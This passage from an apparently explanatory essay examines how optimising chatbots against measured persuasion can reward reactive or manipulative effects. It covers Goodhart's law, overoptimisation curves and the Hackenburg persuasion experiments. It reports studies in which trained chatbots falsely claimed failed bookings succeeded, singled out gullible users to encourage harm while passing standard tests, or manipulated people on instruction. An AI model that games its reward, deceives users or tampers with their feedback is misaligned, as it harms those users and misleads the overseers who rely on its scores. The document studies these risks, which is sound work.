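| | Measured gain | Real gain | Reactive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Best of 100 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Real attitude change makes up 80% of the measured gain however many replies the chatbot drafts. Going from 12 candidates, the minimum that Hackenburg and colleagues used, to 100 would add 1.6 points of real change and 0.4 points of reactivity. Stronger selection alone therefore doesn't distort the target.

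The share does depend on how much reactivity varies. This table keeps the standard deviation of the real effects at 2 and picks the best of 12:

| Standard deviation of reactive effects | Measured gain | Real gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 4 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 20% |

The measured gain more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the real gain falls by more than half. A developer who saw only the measured gains would prefer the conditions in the bottom row.

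The meta-analysis of 52 demand studies gives some idea of how much reactivity can vary. The range it predicts for new studies implies that true effects differ between studies by about 0.34 standard deviations. The replies of a single chatbot probably differ less, because those studies used very different tasks.

Real reward models also make prediction errors, and selection favours replies whose effects the model overestimates. Developers can detect this by testing the chosen replies on new people, whose answers will fall short of the prediction. This test doesn't reveal reactivity, because politeness will affect the new people's answers too.

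### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than AI. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind this in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest, regressional Goodhart, with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidates will tend to be less exceptional as players than they are in height. The 80% calculation is another example.

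In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that was trained only on cases where longer answers were better, so it keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. Informative answers may tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the system under evaluation manipulates the measure.

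Even in the regressional case, the measure becomes less useful for telling the best candidates apart. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the correlation between measured and real effects is 0.89 across all replies, but only about 0.53 among the 1% with the highest measured effects. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal distributions this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this outcome benign because the real value of the selected candidates keeps rising.

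### Rare replies with very large reactive effects

The constant share depends on the normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. Suppose instead that 99 replies in 100 have no reactive effect and the remaining one adds 10 points, perhaps because it tells Nadia that the project will lose its funding if people don't come round to the tax. The standard deviation of the reactive effects is still 1 point, but stronger selection now does harm:

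| Reactive effects | Best of 12: measured gain | Best of 12: real gain | Best of 100: measured gain | Best of 100: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| One reply in 100 adds 10 points | 3.9 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

A set of 12 drafts has an 11% chance of containing a reply like this, and a set of 100 has a 63% chance. When one appears, the chatbot nearly always chooses it, whatever its effect on her attitude. With thousands of drafts, the real gain in her attitude would recover, because the chatbot could choose the most persuasive of many such replies.

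The real gain need not recover if the reactive effects have no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a score that is the sum of a real value V and an independent error X. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then under some technical conditions

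E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Candidates with enormous scores are then no better, on average, than candidates picked at random. An enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error, so it provides almost no evidence about V. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is instead independent and has a light enough tail, and V has no upper limit, the expected value of V grows without limit as the score rises.

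El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the result of strict selection depends on whether the real effects or the errors in the measure have the heavier tail. If the real effects do, the measure becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the error has a very heavy tail, strict selection can do harm even when the measure correlates closely with the goal. Their rough rule for such cases is to select at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. At ρ = 0.9, that is about the top 48%. Picking the best of 12 would require a correlation of about 0.997.

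Developers often try to prevent such problems with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails when the score is heavy-tailed. A chatbot could behave normally in 999 conversations out of 1,000 and receive a score 10,000 points too high in the other, which would raise its average score by 10. If the errors are larger but occur in fewer conversations, the penalty can shrink towards zero while the average score stays as high as before.

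Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. For the larger one, the scores of 16,000 ordinary replies were close to normal, and a search for text that would earn extreme scores found only small improvements. This is some reassurance about those models. Attitude scales also limit how extreme an answer can be, because they have a maximum, such as 100. But a bonus of only 10 points reversed the benefit of selection in the example above, and a 100-point scale leaves room for a bonus of that size.

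### When real and reactive effects are related

A reply that pressures people may get polite agreement and leave them privately annoyed. Real and reactive effects are then negatively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what happens if both effects follow normal distributions. With a covariance of c between them,

real share = (Var(A) + c) / (Var(A) + Var(R) + 2c).

A negative correlation between real and reactive effects can raise or lower the real share of the gain, depending on which effects vary more. If real effects vary more, the share rises, because politeness adds less to the scores of the most persuasive replies and the measured gain understates their real effect. If reactive effects vary more, the share falls, and the real gain becomes negative once the covariance c is below −Var(A). The table again shows results for choosing the best of 12.

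| Standard deviations | Correlation | Measured gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 2, reactive 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Real 2, reactive 1 | −0.75 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Real 1, reactive 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Real 1, reactive 2 | −0.75 | 2.3 | −0.6 |

In the last row, selection makes people's attitudes less favourable but their answers more favourable. Picking the best of 100 would make this worse, with a measured gain of 3.5 and a real loss of 0.9. This result requires both a strong negative correlation and a lot of variation in reactivity.

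Real and reactive effects can also be dependent without being correlated. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it varies widely among middling outputs and is always zero for the rest. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors in their favour. A developer who checked only that the measure was right on average at each level of quality would miss the problem.

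### When attitudes get harder to change

People usually run out of easily changed opinions before they run out of ways to be obliging. Let x be the effort a chatbot puts into changing attitudes and y the effort it puts into changing answers. Effort might mean words in a ten-minute conversation, since a sentence spent on flattery can't also explain what the tax pays for. The total is fixed, so x + y = B, and

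measured effect = 4√x + y.

The first term is the real effect, which has diminishing returns. One more unit of x adds about 2/√x points, while one more unit of y always adds 1. Effort on attitudes therefore adds more points until x = 4, where 2/√x = 1. A system that maximises the measured effect puts all effort beyond those 4 units into changing answers.

| Total effort B | Effort on attitudes | Effort on answers | Measured effect | Real effect | Real effect if all effort went into attitudes |
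|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 16 |

At B = 9, the system gives up 4 points of real effect to raise the measured effect from 12 to 13. The problem appears only as the optimiser gets stronger. A weak optimiser, with a budget of 4 or less, only persuades, so it would pass every test in this example.

The real effect stops growing here, but it would fall if the system found a better way to change answers. For example, if each unit of y were worth 2 points, the system would put nothing into attitudes beyond x = 1. At B = 9 the measured effect would rise to 20 and the real effect would drop to 4.

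All this assumes that changing answers never gets harder, but eventually it must. Nadia may add 5 points to please a chatbot, but she is unlikely to add 50. If reactive effects level off sooner than real ones, further optimisation will eventually go back to changing attitudes. Nobody can tell from the measured effect alone which kind of effect levels off first, because the measured effect rises in both cases.

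### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before results get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on about 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

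The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, βd becomes β log d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

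Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce a fall like this, since the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. Larger proxies and more training data delayed or softened the decline. The KL penalty did no more than stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

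The experiment leaves out reactivity. In an attitude study, the gold score corresponds to people's answers, Y, and a falling gold score would mean less favourable answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't capture a mismatch between people's labels and what they actually want. A chatbot could reach the peak of its curve, and new respondents could confirm the full measured effect, even if much of that effect came from respondents being polite.

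This also limits how much fresh feedback can help. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning would add βd log k to the final gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each further round adds less. New ratings correct the reward model's mistakes about how people answer, but they contain the same reactivity as the old ones.

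Later studies have found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without training a separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, a model's reward rose between the 15th and 45th steps of training while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model cited more sources, wrote longer answers and used more legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

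Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger gold model. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows no faster than

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If data is the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about 40%. The peak gains in their experiments fitted the square root of log M closely, although log M itself fitted almost as well in several of the tests. The theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many normally distributed values from noisy comparisons, much like the example of the 12 replies. It doesn't cover errors that all the labels share, which no amount of data would average out.

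*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result about AI systems that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective. Under certain conditions, very capable systems tend to produce catastrophic outcomes, while limiting their capabilities by the right amount produces valuable ones. A survey score that goes too high is a far smaller problem, but in both cases the harm comes from how well the system pursues its objective.

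### Influencing the people who give the feedback

So far the chatbot has tried replies on people whose ways of answering stay the same. Over a longer period, it can also change the people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when a system can earn more reward by interfering with the process that supplies it. A system has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event leads to more reward. When the reward comes from people's feedback, improperly influencing that feedback is called feedback tampering. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes one of their examples, a simulated robot that should collect diamonds but is initially rewarded for rocks. Passing the user would correct the mistake, so the robot can earn more reward by walking around them.

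A persuasive chatbot meets both conditions in two ways. It can change what Nadia thinks of the tax or how she answers, and either change raises its score. Only the developers' intention determines which change is the task and which is tampering.

When the target is users' approval of a chatbot's replies, even a real change of attitude may be tampering. The chatbot could raise its ratings by giving better advice or by gradually making its users easier to please, and the higher ratings could be sincere in either case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes such cases formally by letting a person's standards depend on what the system has done. The same reply can then be good by a user's new standards but bad by their old ones. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which standards to follow, and finds that each either fails to rule out undesirable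 influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

A system doesn't need to plan any of this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy improves if it learns more about its users, but also if its recommendations change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the system doesn't act on it, and warns that changing the training method can make the system start acting on it. A chatbot that has never manipulated its users could therefore start doing so after an apparently harmless change to its training.

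Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed this kind of behaviour in simulations. They took a safety-trained chatbot and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Within a few rounds, a flight-booking chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. The simulated customer couldn't see the error and rated the answer well. A real customer might sincerely approve of the reply until she got to the airport and found she had no booking.

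In another task, simulated users discussed personal problems with the chatbot. Only some of them gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when they made up just 2% of the users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the others appropriately. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Because the researchers wrote the gullible users into the simulation, the experiment can't show how common such people are, but it does show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify them if they exist.

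### Why tests with fixed materials aren't enough

Most of the survey experiments that found little sign of demand effects used a handful of texts that researchers had already written for other purposes. These experiments estimate how much reactivity those texts produce, whereas an optimiser searches for the texts that produce the most, which may not exist yet.

If researchers test 50 ordinary replies from a chatbot and none has a large reactive effect, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of its replies do. But at a rate of 6%, a set of 12 drafts would include at least one such reply about half the time, and the drafts from a ten-turn conversation, with 12 per turn, would almost certainly include one. If the researchers tested 300 replies and found none, they could rule out any rate above about 1%. At 1%, the drafts from the same ten turns would still have a 70% chance of including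 one. Reinforcement learning makes the test even less informative, because it can turn a reply that the original chatbot almost never gave into one that the trained chatbot gives all the time.

A strong correlation between measure and goal in ordinary outputs doesn't prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

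| Output | How often the original model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the original model's outputs, and a small sample might not include output 3 at all. Choosing the candidate with the highest reward improves quality at first, because it favours output 1 over output 2. The average quality of the chosen output rises from 0.74 to 0.84 with four candidates, but falls to 0.47 with 100, because output 3 is usually among them.

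Averages also hide reactivity that affects only a few people. If a chatbot gets 20 extra points from 2% of its users and none from the others, the average rises by 0.4 points. A study with 1,000 people in each group, and the standard error of 1.1 points calculated earlier, would almost certainly miss this. An optimiser that can recognise those users doesn't have to detect the effect in an average over everyone.

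Fixed tests have a further weakness if the system changes its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that repeatedly asks a user whether the next item should be higher or lower on some scale. The user's stated preference drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose between recommenders was given the user's original taste but assumed too little drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, test scores and true scores correlated at 0.8. But the version with the highest test score (61,099) had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539.

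The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim it proves that the same thing happens in practice. But it shows why one careful test of the original chatbot isn't enough. Developers would need to test the replies that optimisation has selected, on people who have been using the system, and test again whenever they train it further.

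## What happened when AI systems were optimised for measured persuasion?

In three studies published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbot replies optimised for persuasion on thousands of UK adults. Participants completed 76,977 surveys on 707 political issues, nearly all of them after a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers used conversations from the first study to train a reward model to predict persuasion. The second and third studies compared the same chatbots with and without the reward model.

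These comparisons show whether optimisation raised the attitude ratings people gave. Determining whether it changed their attitudes requires evidence about whether the change lasted and affected their behaviour, and that evidence comes from chatbots not optimised for persuasion.

### How the reward model learned to predict persuasion

Participants rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked to a chatbot and rated the policy again. Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first study to predict, from the text up to each turn, how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

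The researchers also trained the model to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs-up for being compelling, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. They added these tasks to stop the model from memorising quirks of the training conversations. The chatbot used only the persuasion prediction to choose its replies.

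In the second study, the chatbot wrote 12 drafts for each reply it sent, so a typical conversation with seven replies took 84 drafts. In the third study, it wrote 20 drafts for each reply, or 140 for a conversation of the same length.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning chatbots on 9,270 conversations after which people's ratings had risen more than their starting views and backgrounds would predict.

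### A gain of about two points

The second study used two open models, which researchers can download and retrain. Their starting persuasive effect was 7.3 points on the 100-point scale, and selecting replies with the reward model increased it by 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The gain was smaller for frontier models, the most capable commercial systems of the time. It was −0.08 points in the second study (−1.05 to 0.88) and 0.80 in the third (0.33 to 1.26). The combined gain was 0.63 points, on top of a starting effect of 9.8. The table shows each chatbot's effect relative to a control group, with and without the reward model. The Llama results come from the second study and the others from the third.

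| Model | Without the reward model | With the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (small, open) | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (large, open) | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

With the reward model, the small Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models gained less because their drafts were more alike, so the best one was only slightly better than the rest. The drafts at each turn also followed the same persuasion strategy, and they think the reward model would have helped more if the drafts had used different strategies.

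The optimisation was fairly weak. If the 2.32 points built up evenly over seven turns, each choice of draft added about 0.33 points. Picking the best of 12 drafts would gain that much if the differences between drafts that the reward model could predict had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. The invented replies in the earlier selection calculations varied ten times as much. An experiment like this can't show what would happen with thousands of drafts, or with reinforcement learning that retrained the chatbot to seek higher scores.

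OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's answers by 3.50 points more than its August 2024 version, averaged over all the conditions in the third study. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, but this gain in persuasion was larger than the gain from their own reward model.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The reward model led the open chatbots to make 1.15 more checkable factual claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. In the third study, the frontier models made 0.32 more claims (p = 0.054), with no detectable loss of accuracy. A language model with web search checked the claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

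Hackenburg and colleagues think AI conversations persuade mainly through the information they contain. Across the eight persuasion strategies they compared, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the reward model's gain. The other 2 points could have come from better-chosen facts, clearer arguments or a manner that made people more willing to give the desired answer. This estimate is rough because an extra claim may have a different effect when a reward model has selected it.

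The chatbots don't seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. Telling the large Llama model to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points, but persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on successful conversations improved the accuracy of the open chatbots' claims by 4.89 points without a detectable change in persuasion. The reward model was not trained to preserve accuracy.

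Combining the most effective methods made the loss of accuracy much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, given the chatbot, instructions, training and personal information involved. To avoid inflating the result, they made each prediction without using that conversation's outcome. These conversations moved answers by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

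Inaccuracy is a different problem from reactivity, because a false claim can change someone's actual attitude. If the chatbot invents a figure for how much the fuel tax would raise, Nadia may believe it and support the tax for years.

### Could optimised replies have made people more obliging?

Comparing two versions of the same chatbot rules out some alternative explanations that a comparison with a control group leaves open. Both versions argued for their assigned position, so a demand effect that came only from knowing which answer was wanted would cancel out.

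Many participants had already been told the purpose in an earlier study, because the researchers ended each session by explaining that they wanted to find out whether AI could persuade people on political issues. The 76,977 surveys came from only 42,357 people. If nobody took part twice in the same study, about 73% of the surveys in the second and third studies came from people who had been in an earlier one. Knowing the purpose may have inflated the chatbots' total effects, although users of both versions could have known it.

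The repeated participation also makes it harder to generalise the studies' results to other people. On the same assumption, at least 46% of the later surveys came from people who had taken part in the first study, which supplied the reward model's training data. The reward model may have learned how these particular people tend to answer.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the gain from participants' actual answers in new conversations, so prediction errors can't explain it. Dropout doesn't explain it either. When they assumed that people who left before the final questions hadn't changed their minds, the gain for open models fell only from 2.32 to 2.22 points.

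The wording of the questions also gives some protection. On one of the three scales, people rated whether the policy was a bad idea, and the researchers reversed those answers before averaging. If a pleasant conversation made people agree 6 points more with every statement, the average would rise by only (6 − 6 + 6)/3 = 2 points. But reversing a question doesn't help if people work out which answer favours the policy, as Nadia easily could.

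The selected replies may have made people more obliging than ordinary replies did, and the gain is too small to rule this out. The average demand effect in the earlier meta-analysis was 0.21 standard deviations, or about 5 points if the standard deviation is 25. An extra demand effect of less than half that size would account for the whole 2.32-point gain. People who talked to the optimised open chatbots also rated the conversation 3.28 points higher for how much they had learned, but they could have done so because they learned more or because they felt generous.

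If the reward model had worked mainly by identifying unusually obliging people, personal information should have helped it considerably. Giving it users' initial views, demographics and politics added about 0.9 points when it selected replies for open models in the second study. For frontier models in the third study, the gain was 0.35 points, which could be chance. These small gains are weak evidence against this explanation, although an average could hide a large effect on a few people.

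### What remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the first study. Each participant had completed two rounds on different issues, and in the first round some had read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to a chatbot. The table covers people who answered both surveys.

| Treatment | Immediate effect | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
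|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Written message | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

An effect of 3 or 4 points after a month is hard to explain as politeness at the end of a pleasant chat. But by then the conversation had lost almost all of its advantage over the written message. The immediate lead of 2.94 points fell by 2.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 5.21), to about 0.1. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore found that conversation persuades better than text when people answer immediately, but they have no clear evidence that it still does a month later.

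Politeness would explain this well, because people have more reason to be polite to something that has just replied to them than to a paragraph. The extra effect might also have been real but short-lived. Nine minutes of discussion leaves more arguments fresh in the mind than a short text does, and people could have forgotten the extra ones by the second survey.

Participants had no reason to think the follow-up was unrelated to the chatbot. In the original session, the survey had shown them their ratings from before and after the conversation and asked them to explain any difference. Writing an explanation could have helped a new opinion last, or helped them remember their rating. The researchers then told them that the AI was designed to be persuasive and might give inaccurate information, which could have weakened the effect. The results cannot show which influence was stronger.

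The follow-up also can't show whether the reward model's gain lasted. The reward model was trained on the first study's conversations, so nobody in the follow-up had talked to a chatbot that used it. The published paper and its supplement report no persistence results for the second and third studies, which used the optimised chatbots. About 0.8 to 1.0 of the 2.32 points would remain after a month if the gain faded at the same rate as GPT-4o's total effect, but almost nothing would remain if it faded like the advantage of conversation over text.

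Other follow-ups don't settle which is more likely. The chatbots that argued for US presidential candidates kept about a third of their effect after 41 days, much like GPT-4o, and the doorstep conversations about transgender people in Miami still had an effect after three months. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and learning that it is false may affect people for longer than hearing a few good arguments for a tax. None of the three cases involved selection by a persuasion reward model.

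### Petitions, donations and clicks

In April 2026, many of the same researchers reported on what people do after talking to a persuasive chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two preregistered experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. The chatbots were ordinary commercial models instructed to persuade, and no reward model chose their replies.

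Some participants talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone could then sign the petition. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and submitted the form.

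The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Participants in the first experiment also received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate some of it to the organisation. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot donated 8p more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus.

Participants in the first experiment could also raise up to £3 for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty. At the end of the survey, participants could redirect the money to a different charity, and treated participants were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation. In the second experiment, participants decided who should get 25p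 of the researchers' money, and treated participants were 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the organisation.

These results show that the conversations affected more than ratings on a scale. Typing a real name and accepting emails from a campaign takes more commitment than moving a slider. But a chatbot had just spent several minutes asking for the signature, and the form appeared in the same paid session, so some people may have signed to be helpful. The effects on outcomes that required money or effort look small, although pennies and clicks are hard to compare with signatures.

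### Do persuasive conversations also get signatures?

A developer who optimises for reported attitudes may also hope to influence behaviour. For this to work, the conversations that move attitudes most should also produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing the two effects across versions of the treatment.

The first experiment paired each of five AI models with three types of instructions, giving 15 versions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, such as arousing emotion, planning when to sign, imagining later regret and providing facts, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison between effects on support and signing was exploratory in the first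 experiment and preregistered in the second.

Versions in which people reported learning more again had larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures, so a developer who chose a strategy by its effect on reported attitudes would have picked the worst one for signing. Giving facts raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the chatbot combine all the others.

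The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of versions matters here more than the number of people. Treating the versions as independent gives these approximate confidence intervals:

| | Versions compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Smallest correlation that would be significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 0.51 |
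| Second experiment | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 | — |

The true correlation could be moderate or slightly negative. It is unlikely to be close to 1, and the strong correlations with learning show that these comparisons could detect a very close relationship. However, people reported their learning and rated the petition in the same survey. Someone in a generous mood could give higher answers to both, which would make learning and petition ratings look more closely related than they are.

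Signing also varied little between versions, so chance had more influence on how they ranked. In the second experiment, the effects of the eight strategies on signing spanned 7.5 percentage points, while their effects on attitudes ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The test statistic for differences in signing was 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7. By this measure, about 69% of the variation in the estimated effects on signing was real. The remaining noise would make a true correlation of 0.5 look like about 0.4, even if the researchers had measured the effects on attitudes perfectly.

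The first experiment was probably noisier. It had about 430 people in each version, so the standard error of the estimated share who signed could be up to 2.4 points. On average, conversations that focused on facts about the issue raised signing by 12 points and those with randomly chosen instructions raised it by 13, so there was little difference for an attitude measure to predict.

### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

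In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that effects on attitudes were largest among people who didn't already support the petition, while effects on signing were largest among people who did. They concluded that this was not only because supporters had little room left at the top of the attitude scale.

An invented example shows how this could remove the correlation without any misreporting. Of 100 people, 50 rate their support for a petition at 80 and would consider signing, while the other 50 rate it at 30 and wouldn't. One chatbot gives facts that actually raise the doubters' support from 30 to 45, so average support rises by 7.5 points, but nobody signs. Another asks the supporters when they will sign, and 20 of them do so immediately. Signing rises by 20 percentage points, but average support doesn't change.

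Politeness could produce the same pattern if doubters moved a slider to please the chatbot but refused to give their email address. Neither the low correlation nor the rise in signatures therefore shows whether the changes in reported attitudes were real. Many people who signed may have supported the cause all along and only needed someone to ask.

Either explanation creates a similar practical problem for optimisation. A campaign that wants signatures but trains its chatbot on reported attitudes may select conversations that shift the ratings of people who are unlikely to sign. The losses in the second experiment were limited because even the worst strategy for gaining signatures had a large effect. A wider search might find conversations that change ratings a lot but produce hardly any signatures, although neither experiment tested this.

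### A chatbot with instructions to manipulate

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as deliberately getting round a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

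Some participants talked to a version of the chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version with the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told this version not to deceive people. The control group turned over information cards instead. Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, then decided whether to make a commitment in principle and whether to commit money.

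The chatbot manipulated when told to and was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between subjects and between countries. How often the chatbot used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was. Persuasion scores are therefore an unreliable warning of manipulation, since either can rise without the other.

The control group makes the study useful for thinking about demand effects because its cards also favoured one side, so people in every group could work out which answer the material supported. That knowledge is therefore less likely to explain a difference between the chatbot and the cards than it would be if the control were a conversation about recycling. But people may still be more polite to a chatbot than to a card. Akbulut and colleagues also tested a model that followed instructions, so the study doesn't show whether training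 on attitude measures would teach a chatbot to manipulate.

### How far the evidence goes

Each of the main results rules out some explanations based on reactivity, but not others.

| Result | Explanations it makes unlikely | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points for open models | Errors in the reward model's predictions; a demand effect equal for both versions of the chatbot | Selected replies that make people more obliging; enthusiasm that soon fades |
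| 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month | Politeness that ends with the conversation | Remembering an earlier answer; wanting to help the same researchers again |
| Petition signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | The idea that only ratings changed | Signing to be helpful; existing supporters who needed a reminder |
| Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than one-sided cards did | A demand effect that comes only from knowing which side the material favours | Politeness towards the chatbot |

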